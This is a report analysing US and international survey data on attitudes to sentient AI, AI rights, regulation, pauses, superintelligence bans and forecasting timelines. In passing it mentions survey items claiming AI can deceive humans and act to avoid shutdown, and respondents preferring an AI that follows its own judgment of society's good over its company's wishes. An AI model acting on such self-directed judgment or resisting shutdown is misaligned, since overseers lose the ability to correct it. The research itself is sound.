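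Gault's article also says that people dislike AI more as they interact with it more. AIMS gives little support for this as a claim about individuals, since a population-wide trend can't show whose opinions changed. In the 2024 data, people who read and watched more about AI tended to have more moral concern for it. This doesn't show that exposure creates sympathy, since they may have sought out such material because they were already interested.

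### Moral concern and support for a ban

Most people want to respect sentient AI, and most also want to ban its development. These majorities overlap. If nearly everyone gave an opinion on both questions in the 2026 wave, at least 32% must have agreed with both (63 + 69 − 100).

Wanting to prevent suffering can lead someone both to oppose creating sentient AI and to want any that exists to be treated well. A person who believes that companies would create sentient AI by the million and make it work without rest has a moral reason to stop them from making any. Similarly, many people oppose breeding dogs that can hardly breathe but would treat such a dog kindly. People may also oppose creating an AI because they fear it would be dangerous, and still think it wrong to torture one that exists.

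Fear seems to be a more common motive than compassion for supporting bans. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents who were more worried about AI or more cautious about developing it tended to care less about how people treat it. If compassion were the main reason for supporting bans, we would expect the opposite. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14% disagreed. The supplement's results are correlations, so they don't show that fear reduces sympathy. People's wish for AI to be subservient was not clearly related to their fear or sympathy, so someone can want obedient AI without being especially afraid of it or indifferent to it.

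Support for a ban also depends on the question. In 2024, 57% of the Prolific sample in AIMS supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". The same year, Dreksler and colleagues asked people on Prolific whether governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and only 31% agreed, while 41% disagreed. Part of the gap arises because AIMS excludes people with no opinion. Without those who answered "neither" or "I don't know", agreement in the Dreksler survey would be 43%, still 14 points lower. The word "global" may have made a ban more attractive by removing the worry that other countries would go ahead anyway. "Sentience" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience".

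### Protection, rights and freedom to act

When people answer a question about "legal rights", it is unclear which rights they have in mind. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked about separate items in a survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. Respondents were asked to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, defined as the capacity to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view. They then said what the system should have or do. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each item below. The percentages combine "somewhat" and "strongly", and leave out those who were neutral or didn't know.

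| An AI with subjective experience should... | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% | 8% |
| be accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| have "computing rights" | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| receive the same respect and treatment as people | 49% | 33% | 43% | 37% |
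| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| act freely, outside the control of others | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

The public is more willing to accept protection for AI than other ways of empowering it. Each percentage for the public has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the order of the four items between 48% and 55% is uncertain, but the gap between those items and the last two is much too large to be due to chance. Protection from mistreatment limits what people may do to an AI but leaves them in charge of it, whereas voting would give it a say in human affairs, and freedom from control would prevent people from stopping it.

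The comparison with pets fits this pattern, since the owner of a well-protected dog still decides where it lives and when it eats. Someone who wants AI to be treated this way could also be among the 85% of AIMS respondents who want sentient AI to be subservient. They might well oppose "legal rights for AI" if they took the phrase to mean citizenship or the vote. In AIMS in 2023, 38% supported legal rights, which is close to the 36% here for civil and political rights and well below the 48% for legal protection. The samples and questions differ, so this is only a hint about how people understand "legal rights".

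Dreksler and colleagues' examples of computing rights were updates and maintenance, access to energy, and self-development. An owner would usually provide the first two out of self-interest, to keep the program current and running. Self-development is more serious because an AI that could develop itself as it liked might become harder to control. The public was 15 points more favourable to computing rights than the researchers surveyed, a difference that held up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Perhaps the researchers thought more about self-development, while the public thought more about maintenance.

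Researchers were more likely than the public to favour legal protection, by 9 points, a gap about as large as chance alone could produce between groups of this size. The public was more sharply divided, with 28% strongly in favour and 18% strongly against, compared with 24% and 10% of researchers. Technical knowledge evidently doesn't make people dismiss the idea that an AI could deserve protection. These researchers may not be typical of their field, since only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not the survey's specific subject, which should at least have limited the number who joined because they cared about AI feelings.

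Both groups were much more willing to give AI duties than rights. Among the public, 77% would hold an AI with subjective experience accountable, while 51% would deny it the freedom to act outside the control of others. If the same people answered both items, at least 28% held both views (77 + 51 − 100). This combination is strange because people usually blame someone less for acts that another person controlled. Respondents may have meant that an AI should face correction or shutdown if it does harm. If so, accountability is closer to controlling AI than to empowering it.

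The item on freedom also combines two ideas, acting freely and not being under anyone's control. Someone who would let an AI choose its own work but want humans to keep an off switch has no obvious way to answer. Asking about the two ideas separately would probably show more than 33% support for limited freedom, although no result here tests that.

### How much protection, and how sure people need to be

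People are much less likely to support protecting the welfare of AI than that of animals, and slightly less likely than that of businesses. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose welfare society should protect for its own sake, 91% of the public agreed for animals, 49% for businesses and other organisations, and 43% for AI with subjective experience. Corporations in the United States already have legal rights, such as owning property and suing, so a group can have rights even when public concern for its welfare is only moderate. Legislators gave corporations those rights largely because they are useful to people, and an AI might get some rights for the same reason.

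The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the median researcher wanted to be 65% confident. In 2024, the public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience was 5%. Most people could therefore oppose rights for current AI and support some protection for a future AI without changing their principles. They would need evidence that the future AI had subjective experience, however, and both groups' median estimate of the chance that humans could tell was only 60%.

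The Prolific sample may understate public sympathy for AI. Pauketat and colleagues found in a 2024 comparison that Prolific users had less moral concern for AI than the panel sample and also saw less risk in it. The Prolific users were more educated and more liberal, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel sample. But differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI accounted for only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so weighting the Prolific answers on those traits would barely reduce the gap.

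Pauketat and colleagues treat the panel sample as the standard, which is reasonable because it matches the census on more traits. But commercial panels can contain bogus respondents, whose careless agreement would make a sample look both more sympathetic to AI and more afraid of it. The panel sample did look more sympathetic and more afraid than the Prolific sample. The exact level of support for protecting AI is therefore uncertain, but careless answers would affect every item on the Dreksler list, so they can't easily explain why protection is so much more popular than freedom from human control.

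## Do people want AI development slowed, regulated or stopped?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI and slower development. Support for stopping development ranges from 30% when people can choose a slowdown instead to about two-thirds when they are asked only about a pause. Pollsters rarely ask the same people about every measure from safety standards to a ban, so when one measure gets less support than another, the difference may come from how the questions were asked.

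### Safety standards and testing

Safety standards are the mildest of these measures and among the most popular. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on September 30, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Questions about safety often leave out any downside, so this one is a better test of support than most. But it didn't specify how much slower development would be, and some supporters might accept a delay of a month but not five years.

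Quinnipiac also asked how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, without mentioning delay, and 91% called it very or somewhat important. The small difference between 91% and 86% suggests that the prospect of slower development deters few people.

The word "independent" probably increased support for the standards. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want someone else to set the standards. Fear for human survival may also have contributed, since 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten it, including 38% who were very concerned. But 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and 86% supported the standards, so at least 11% supported them without much fear of extinction (86 + 25 − 100). More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents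 doing so on their own (33%).

An off switch is about as popular as safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Majorities in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute, which polls the public on advanced AI to inform policymakers, ran the survey on June 10 and 11. The sample came from web panels, but the institute weighted answers partly by whether respondents had passed attention checks, which should reduce the influence of careless ones.

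Compulsory testing before release is stricter, because it can keep a product off the market. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about 73% of adults supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Many of the same people also supported regulating AI like software, a much looser model, since American software companies can usually release a product without anyone's approval. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that the software model was more popular than an immediate pause, which 64% supported, so at least about 37% supported both models (73 + 64 − 100). Many respondents therefore probably wanted some regulation but had no firm view about what kind.

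### A slower pace

Different pollsters get very similar results when they ask whether AI is moving too fast. Labow reports that 64% of adults thought so in AP-NORC's survey of late September 2026. The figure was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65% around the beginning of June, according to YouGov (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar result among registered voters for a slightly different question about the *use* of AI.

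| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (registered voters) | Early 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29 to June 1, 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24 to 28, 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The "about right" answers vary more, partly because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

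Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown when AP-NORC published its results. These calls can't have created the majority who think AI is developing too fast, because that majority already existed in February.

They may have affected the two parties differently. In AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 71% and 66% in a YouGov survey a few months earlier. President Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters used different samples and questions, so the change may not be real. The parties already differed on regulation in June and July, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey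 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Most people who think AI is moving too fast also seem to want it slowed down, though a person could think the first without wanting the second, for example because they expect China to carry on regardless. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's collection of poll results, cites a March survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. That is almost the same as the share who call the pace too fast, although agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between two.

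Larger majorities favour caution when pollsters offer only two choices. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents preferred slow development that gets AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later, and 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if they make mistakes. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

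Both questions mention a benefit of speed, which makes the result more persuasive. But people who were content with the current pace had to choose a side, and many probably chose the one that sounded more prudent. The cautious options also offer more than a delay. Axios's version links slowness with getting AI right, but a slow company can still make mistakes, and a voter who wants careful work may not mind if it is also fast.

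### Stopping when slowing is an option

When people can choose between slowing AI development and stopping it, more choose to slow it. Quinnipiac asked respondents which of four options for American AI companies came closest to their view. Of those respondents, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated.

This is the clearest evidence of where majority support ends, because the same people chose among the measures in a single question. 77% wanted at least a slowdown, but fewer than half of those wanted a stop. The CBS News poll, published on September 18, also found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it.

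Some people who are very worried about extinction still don't support a stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned about human survival and 30% chose to stop, so at least 8% were very concerned but didn't choose to stop. They may have thought that safety standards would be enough, or that stopping American companies would leave AI development to foreign ones. The 30% didn't necessarily want a long halt either, because the option they chose would allow companies to resume once somebody could evaluate the systems.

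### The Future of Life Institute survey

A pause was more than twice as popular in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which the consulting firm Bryson Gillette conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The firm contacted 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel. It found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. It also found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 5% wanted companies to develop such AI "as quickly as possible".

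The institute, which campaigns on the issue, concluded that the public had given policymakers a "clear mandate" for strong, independent oversight. That conclusion depends on the wording of the survey's questions and on whether pollsters with less at stake get similar answers.

Respondents rated each approach separately, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", so they could support several at once. At least 37% supported both a pause and slow development (73 + 64 − 100). They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but other combinations are harder to explain. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular approach, so some must have supported both. A few of these may have been bogus respondents who agreed with everything. "Support" in this survey means that people found an approach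 acceptable, not that they preferred it to the others.

This probably explains most of the difference from Quinnipiac. The two results would agree if about seven in ten (34/47) of the people who chose a slowdown in Quinnipiac's poll also found a pause acceptable, which seems plausible. However, the surveys were a year apart, and "proven safe" is a higher standard than "can be evaluated".

The institute describes the 5% as the share who support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This makes the group look smaller than it is, because respondents could also choose development through normal business processes. The two options together still drew a small minority, 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI, which the survey described as systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

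The survey also described superhuman AI to respondents before asking their opinions. It said such AI could plan in ways that "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also mentioned the enormous benefits that supporters expect. Respondents then rated reasons for and against development, from ending disease to the potential extinction of humanity. If the questions came in the same order as the results, people had just considered both extinction and cures when they answered the question on a pause. The survey presented both sides, but its results describe people who have thought about advanced AI more than most of the public has.

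The institute also reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those who scored high on a test about what AI can already do, 71% thought expert-level AI should wait for proof of safety or never be developed, compared with 45% of those who scored low. But respondents got points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. People who are afraid of AI are more likely to give those answers, so the test partly measures fear. Among respondents who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, an unusually high 46% favoured unrestricted development.

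Pollsters with less at stake also find majority support for regulation. In June and July 2026, Annenberg found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025.

However, heavy regulation may be somewhat less popular than 73% suggests. When Rutgers researchers made people choose between strict and minimal regulation, 59% chose strict and 25% chose minimal. That is still a large majority for strict regulation, but the 25% is about twice the 12% who opposed strong regulation in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Quinnipiac and CBS did not confirm the support for a pause, as both found that people preferred a slowdown.

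### Bans on superintelligence

Support for a ban depends on whether the ban is permanent. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% thought that companies should not develop superhuman AI under current conditions. This included 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it after proof that it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof first. More people wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI, but most did not want one for either.

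Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September 2026, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

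The 58% includes voters who would never allow superintelligence and voters who might allow it later. If these voters divided as the adults in the 2025 survey did, about 27% of all voters would want a permanent ban (58 × 30/64). Some of the 58% may have objected to *companies* building superintelligence and been more willing to let a public laboratory do it. For these reasons, the difference between 64% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 doesn't show that opposition fell.

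Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports even more support for a combined proposal. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. Over two-thirds of the voters agreed with it. A voter who liked the regulator but had doubts about the ban would have to accept or reject both.

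The bill also applies to programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. If the pollster explained this, the ban would have been easier to support, because hardly anyone wants a machine that people can't turn off. Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition mentioned only the AI's abilities.

Support for the strongest measures falls below half only when respondents are also offered a milder option. When people judge each measure on its own, majorities support even a pause and oppose superintelligence. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would press the stop button.

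| Measure | Support | Poll | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Support or oppose |
| Regulation like pharmaceuticals, with testing before deployment | about 73% | Future of Life Institute | Each approach rated separately |
| Slowing down or stopping | 77% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Two of four options combined |
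| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% | Future of Life Institute | Each approach rated separately |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll | One of four options |
| No superintelligence built by companies | 58% | Mousicos | Support or oppose |
| No superhuman AI, ever | 30% | Bryson Gillette | One of several options |

### Preferences in seven countries

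In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren of the University of Gothenburg and Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested how people weigh safety against innovation when they also have to consider who makes the rules.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package was one of eight possible proposals for regulating AI, which differed in three ways: their purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare,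 and chose the better one in each pair. Before each set of three, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Suppose someone prefers national safety rules from technology firms to international innovation rules from governments. We can't tell from that one choice which feature mattered. But over many thousands of choices, safety proposals come from governments, and are international, as often as innovation proposals. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

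Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (about 56% versus 44% of the time). These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.12/(2 × 0.57)).

That is well below the 77% in the Axios poll who wanted companies to develop AI slowly. The gap may be partly because respondents also had to consider the other two features, and some must have chosen carelessly, which pulls every result towards 50%. The two results are also not directly comparable, because an innovation proposal was still a form of regulation. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so people generally preferred one kind of regulation to another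 without rejecting either.

The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three fields, but views on who should regulate varied. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and technology firms for the workplace, but favoured governments for policing and warfare. They preferred international to national rules in every field, most strongly for warfare, where a country that restricts its own AI has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

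Safety proposals were most popular in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and less so in Brazil, South Africa and especially India. In China the preference for them was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, so people can want regulation without wanting it to put safety first.

Respondents in China and the United States were also the only ones who didn't prefer international rules. Chinese respondents favoured national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The experiment didn't test any proposal to slow, pause or ban AI, so it can't show whether people outside the United States also prefer a slowdown to a stop.

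## Do answers change when the question is about the distant future?

No pollster seems to have asked the same question about empowering or controlling AI for both the near and distant future, so nobody knows how much the time horizon changes the answers. A pollster could easily test this by asking half of a sample whether AI should control most public policy in five years, and the other half whether it should in fifty. Existing surveys suggest that people become warier when a question describes a more powerful AI, but they don't show how a later date alone would affect the answers.

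### Period, power and the year of the survey

Some questions about the future name a period, while others specify only how powerful the AI is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used both kinds. One statement was that human doctors would still be better than AI at managing medical treatment "in 10–20 years", and another was that humans might no longer be able to turn AI systems off once the systems become "sufficiently advanced".

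The statement about doctors gives a date but leaves respondents to judge how good AI will be by then. The statement about turning AI off gives a vague level of power and no date. Someone who expects sufficiently advanced AI in two years is answering about her own near future, while someone who expects it in a century is answering about people who aren't born yet. If respondents worried more about this statement than about a similar one on today's AI, the reason could be the AI's greater power, its distance in time, or both.

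Ordinary changes in opinion over time can also be mistaken for an effect of asking about the distant future. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults each, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Across decisions such as medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners, the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Both surveys asked the same questions, so the rise can't be explained by a change in the period they asked about or the AI they described.

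Hiring was a partial exception. The share who would let AI decide on job applicants under human oversight rose from 17.7% to 20.1%. This 2.4-point rise may be due to chance, since the margin of error for the change is about 2.8 points even if everyone in both surveys answered the question.

Opinions about the distant future can change just as quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys that asked American local officials in 2022 and 2023 about AI's effects up to 2100. The officials were more pessimistic in 2023. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, and the officials evidently based their long-term expectations on recent news.

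If a 2018 result about a future AI differs from a 2026 result about present AI, it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the time horizon.

### Ordinary AI and high-level machine intelligence in 2018

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults nearly the same question about AI in general and about a much more powerful kind. Few surveys have compared the same people's answers in this way. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, though, because most people didn't use a chatbot like ChatGPT until more than four years later.

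*General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the survey report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers the first question. Respondents read that AI performs tasks or makes decisions that usually require human intelligence. They then saw five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14, and said whether they supported developing AI.

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* covers machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human.

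| Answer | Developing AI | Developing high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41% | 31% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% |
| Neither | 28% | 29% |
| Don't know | 10% | 12% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by 19 percentage points for AI but by only 4 for high-level machine intelligence. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for the more powerful kind, with a margin of error of 0.04, so chance can't explain the difference. People who favoured one tended to favour the other (correlation 0.61), but many supported them to different degrees.

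Neither question named a period, but most respondents thought high-level machine intelligence would probably exist within a decade. When GovAI asked how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The fall in support is therefore better evidence of how people respond to more powerful AI than of how they respond to the distant future.

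Power may not be the whole explanation either. The question about AI followed examples such as translation and disease diagnosis, which make the technology sound useful. Respondents could easily read the definition of high-level machine intelligence to mean that a machine would do their jobs better than they could. Some may have opposed losing their jobs without having a particular view on how intelligent machines should become.

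Answers also depend on how advanced the described AI seems at the time of the survey. One example in the 2018 definition was asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent would. Chatbots now do this routinely, so a pollster who reused the definition today would be describing something partly familiar.

Among respondents with a four-year college degree, 57% supported developing AI, compared with 29% of those with a high school education or less. But when GovAI compared people who were equally supportive of AI in general, graduates were more opposed to high-level machine intelligence than others. Perhaps they knew AI mainly as a tool in their own work and didn't want it to replace them. So it is risky to infer a group's opinion of very powerful AI from its opinion of AI in general, even if the group seems friendly to the technology.

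### Danger within ten years and in the long run

Zhang and Dafoe's survey also asked about the harm AI might do, both within ten years and in the long run. At the start, each respondent considered five of 15 possible global risks, such as natural disasters, cyber attacks and the adverse consequences of AI. A global risk was something that could seriously hurt at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was to happen within the next ten years and how bad it would be. AI ranked among the less likely and less harmful of the 15.

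People were gloomier when the question was about "the long run". When asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could exist one day, 34% expected its overall impact on humanity to be bad. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues surveys about AI, lists the answers: 5% extremely good, 21% good on balance, 21% neutral, 22% bad on balance, 12% extremely bad (possibly including human extinction), and 18% don't know.

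GovAI suggests two ways to reconcile these results. The average American may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or may have feared advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. The second explanation would mean that the time horizon affects what people expect from AI, but not whether they want to control it.

However, respondents' answers imply that they saw a roughly 43% chance of a catastrophe from AI even within ten years. They put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in that time at 54%, and GovAI calculates that they put the chance of harm at 80% if it did, assuming that only such AI could cause the catastrophe (0.80 × 0.54 ≈ 0.43). AI ranked low mainly because respondents thought the other disasters were even more likely. On average, their answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years.

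The format of the question probably inflated all of these estimates. GovAI's *Appendix B* shows that the middle of the seven likelihood options was a 40–60% chance, or "equally likely as unlikely". Respondents with no idea how likely a catastrophe is may choose the middle option and appear to give it about an even chance. For this reason, GovAI advises readers not to take the likelihoods literally.

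### How soon people expect advanced AI

More recent surveys confirm that many Americans don't think advanced AI is far off. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey gave a median forecast of five years until sentient AI exists and two years until artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the mental work that humans can.

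*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also reports that the median respondent expected AI to become general first, then to reach human-level abilities and superhuman intelligence shortly afterwards. The survey didn't define these terms, so the order of the forecasts may be more informative than the dates. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is already "general" because it will discuss any subject could give a very early date without expecting anything remarkable to happen.

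The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey defined its terms, and respondents still expected advanced AI soon. About half (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

| Survey | Kind of AI | What respondents expected |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence | 54% chance by 2028 (median answer) |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Sentient AI | Five years away (median answer) |
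| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | AI with subjective experience | 30% chance by 2034 and 60% by 2100 (median answers) |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% of respondents expected it within two years |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 49% of respondents expected it within five years |

Roughly half the public thus takes a question about superhuman AI to be about the near future, while the other half expects it later, thinks it will never happen, or doesn't know when it will. Most of the institute's respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but it is unclear whether they were thinking about the next five years or the next fifty.

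In the same survey, more people wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI, which is another hint that answers depend on how powerful the AI is. The public expects the two within a few years of each other, so the difference in timing probably explains little of that gap.

Comparing people who expect superhuman AI soon with people who expect it later would not isolate the effect of time horizon on how much control they want. Those who expect it soon may also follow the subject more closely, use AI more or fear it more, and any of these could affect their views on control.

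### Asking for a probability or for a date

The results for sentient AI and for AI with subjective experience are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 was 30%. That seems low if the typical American in 2023 expected sentient AI in about five years, which would suggest at least an even chance by 2034. The samples and terms differed, but part of the reason may be that one survey asked for a number of years and the other for a probability.

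Dreksler and colleagues used the two common types of forecasting question. In a fixed-date question, respondents estimate the probability that something will exist by a given year, while in a fixed-probability question, they estimate the year in which that probability will reach a given level, such as 50%.

A perfectly consistent person would give the same information in response to either form of the question. Their beliefs could be drawn as a curve showing how likely they think it is that the technology will exist by each future year. The answer to a fixed-date question is the height of the curve at a certain year, and the answer to a fixed-probability question is the year at which the curve reaches a certain height. A straight line between the public's median answers of 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100 would reach 50% in about 2078 (2034 + 66 × 20/30). If the same people gave a median of 2040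 for the year of a 50% chance, they would be contradicting their other answers.

Few people have such a curve in mind, so they take hints from the question. When a survey mentions 2100, respondents may infer that 2100 is a sensible time for the technology to arrive. They may also feel that almost anything could happen by then and choose a high number. Asking for a year removes those hints, but it also pushes people to name a year for an event they may not expect at all.

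Asking people for the year by which AI with subjective experience will be 90% likely to exist can be asking for an impossible answer. The median member of the public thought there was a 25% chance that such AI would *never* exist. Someone with that view can't put the chance above 75% for any year. AI researchers gave a median of 10% for "never". The public was therefore more inclined than the researchers to think that the technology would never come, even though its estimate for 2034 was slightly higher (30%, against 25%). A survey that asked only for a date could easily miss this combination.

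A pollster asking about control of AI may want to know whether people who think powerful AI is far off are less worried about it. The answer could depend on how the pollster measured "far off".

### Acting now or waiting

Dreksler and colleagues also asked when AI developers should put safeguards in place against the risks of AI with subjective experience. The items covered doing so now, doing so once such systems exist or soon will, and never doing so.

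Most of the public and most of the AI researchers agreed that developers should act now, even though the median respondent in each group thought the technology probably didn't exist yet and had well under a 50% chance of existing within ten years. People evidently can want precautions against a danger without thinking it is close.

The result doesn't show that people would accept fewer controls if they thought the technology was further away. Someone may want safeguards now because the technology could arrive at any moment, or because good safeguards will take decades to work out. People could also agree with both acting now and acting later, since the two were separate statements. For example, a person might want basic safeguards today and stricter ones once the systems exist. To separate these views, the survey would have to make people choose one time to act, and tell some of them that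 experts expect the technology in five years and others that it is expected in fifty.

### A future society run by humans or by AI

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe came closer to asking who should hold power in the distant future. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 Americans on ways to settle moral disagreements, such as democracy, debate between experts, or thinking about the issue for a very long time. Respondents rated how far each would lead to good social policy, first with no setting specified and then in an imaginary future society. Everyone in that society was much smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than today's professors, and they all considered every perspective and tried to find the best solution.

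On average, respondents had more faith in these methods in the imaginary future than in the unspecified setting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were reluctant to trust any distant society with important decisions. But the researchers also described the people of that future as wise and kind, which would make most of us trust their government more.

In a follow-up survey, the decision-makers in the future society were AIs instead of humans, with the same intelligence, education and good intentions, and agreement was much lower. Distance in time can't be the reason, because both societies were in the future. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people trust human decision-makers much more than AI ones.

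That is probably right, but the two descriptions also differed in other ways. In the human version, everyone was wise and had all their physical needs met, while the AI version described only the decision-makers as wise and didn't mention physical needs. Respondents may have pictured themselves as full members of the human-run society but as mere subjects of the AI-run one. The answers also came from separate surveys rather than randomly assigned halves of one sample, and neither sample was nationally representative.

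The same researchers and Beth Barnes then ran a third survey, *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, on AI they considered plausible within five to ten years. A thousand Americans read about an AI working as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee, and rated five sets of instructions for it. Across the settings, the most popular instruction was to think about many possible outcomes and take the action the AI believed would be best for society. Doing whatever the company wanted was very unpopular. Following its users' values was rated well for an assistant but poorly for a government adviser.

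Survey respondents seemed happy to give a near-term AI a lot of discretion but unwilling to let AIs run a society in the distant future. *Aligned with who?*, a short commentary on the surveys, notes this tension and suggests it may come from the difference in context or from noise.

The context seems enough to explain this result. In the third survey, the company had already built the AI, so respondents were choosing its instructions and couldn't reject the AI itself. They may have liked the idea of an AI that aims at the good of society mainly because the alternatives included one that obeys a company. The government adviser's job was also to *help* set policy, which suggests that humans would still be in charge.

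The AI in the third survey would not obviously have seemed nearer in time to respondents, either. The researchers forecast it would arrive in five to ten years, but the descriptions that respondents read gave no date and presented the assistant and the adviser as smarter than the smartest people. Someone who read only those descriptions could easily think the questions were about the distant future.

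The Future of Life Institute's 2017 *Superintelligence survey* asked directly who should control a world with superintelligence. The survey accompanied a book by Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders. Anyone could take it online, and the institute published the answers of the first 14,866 people who did.

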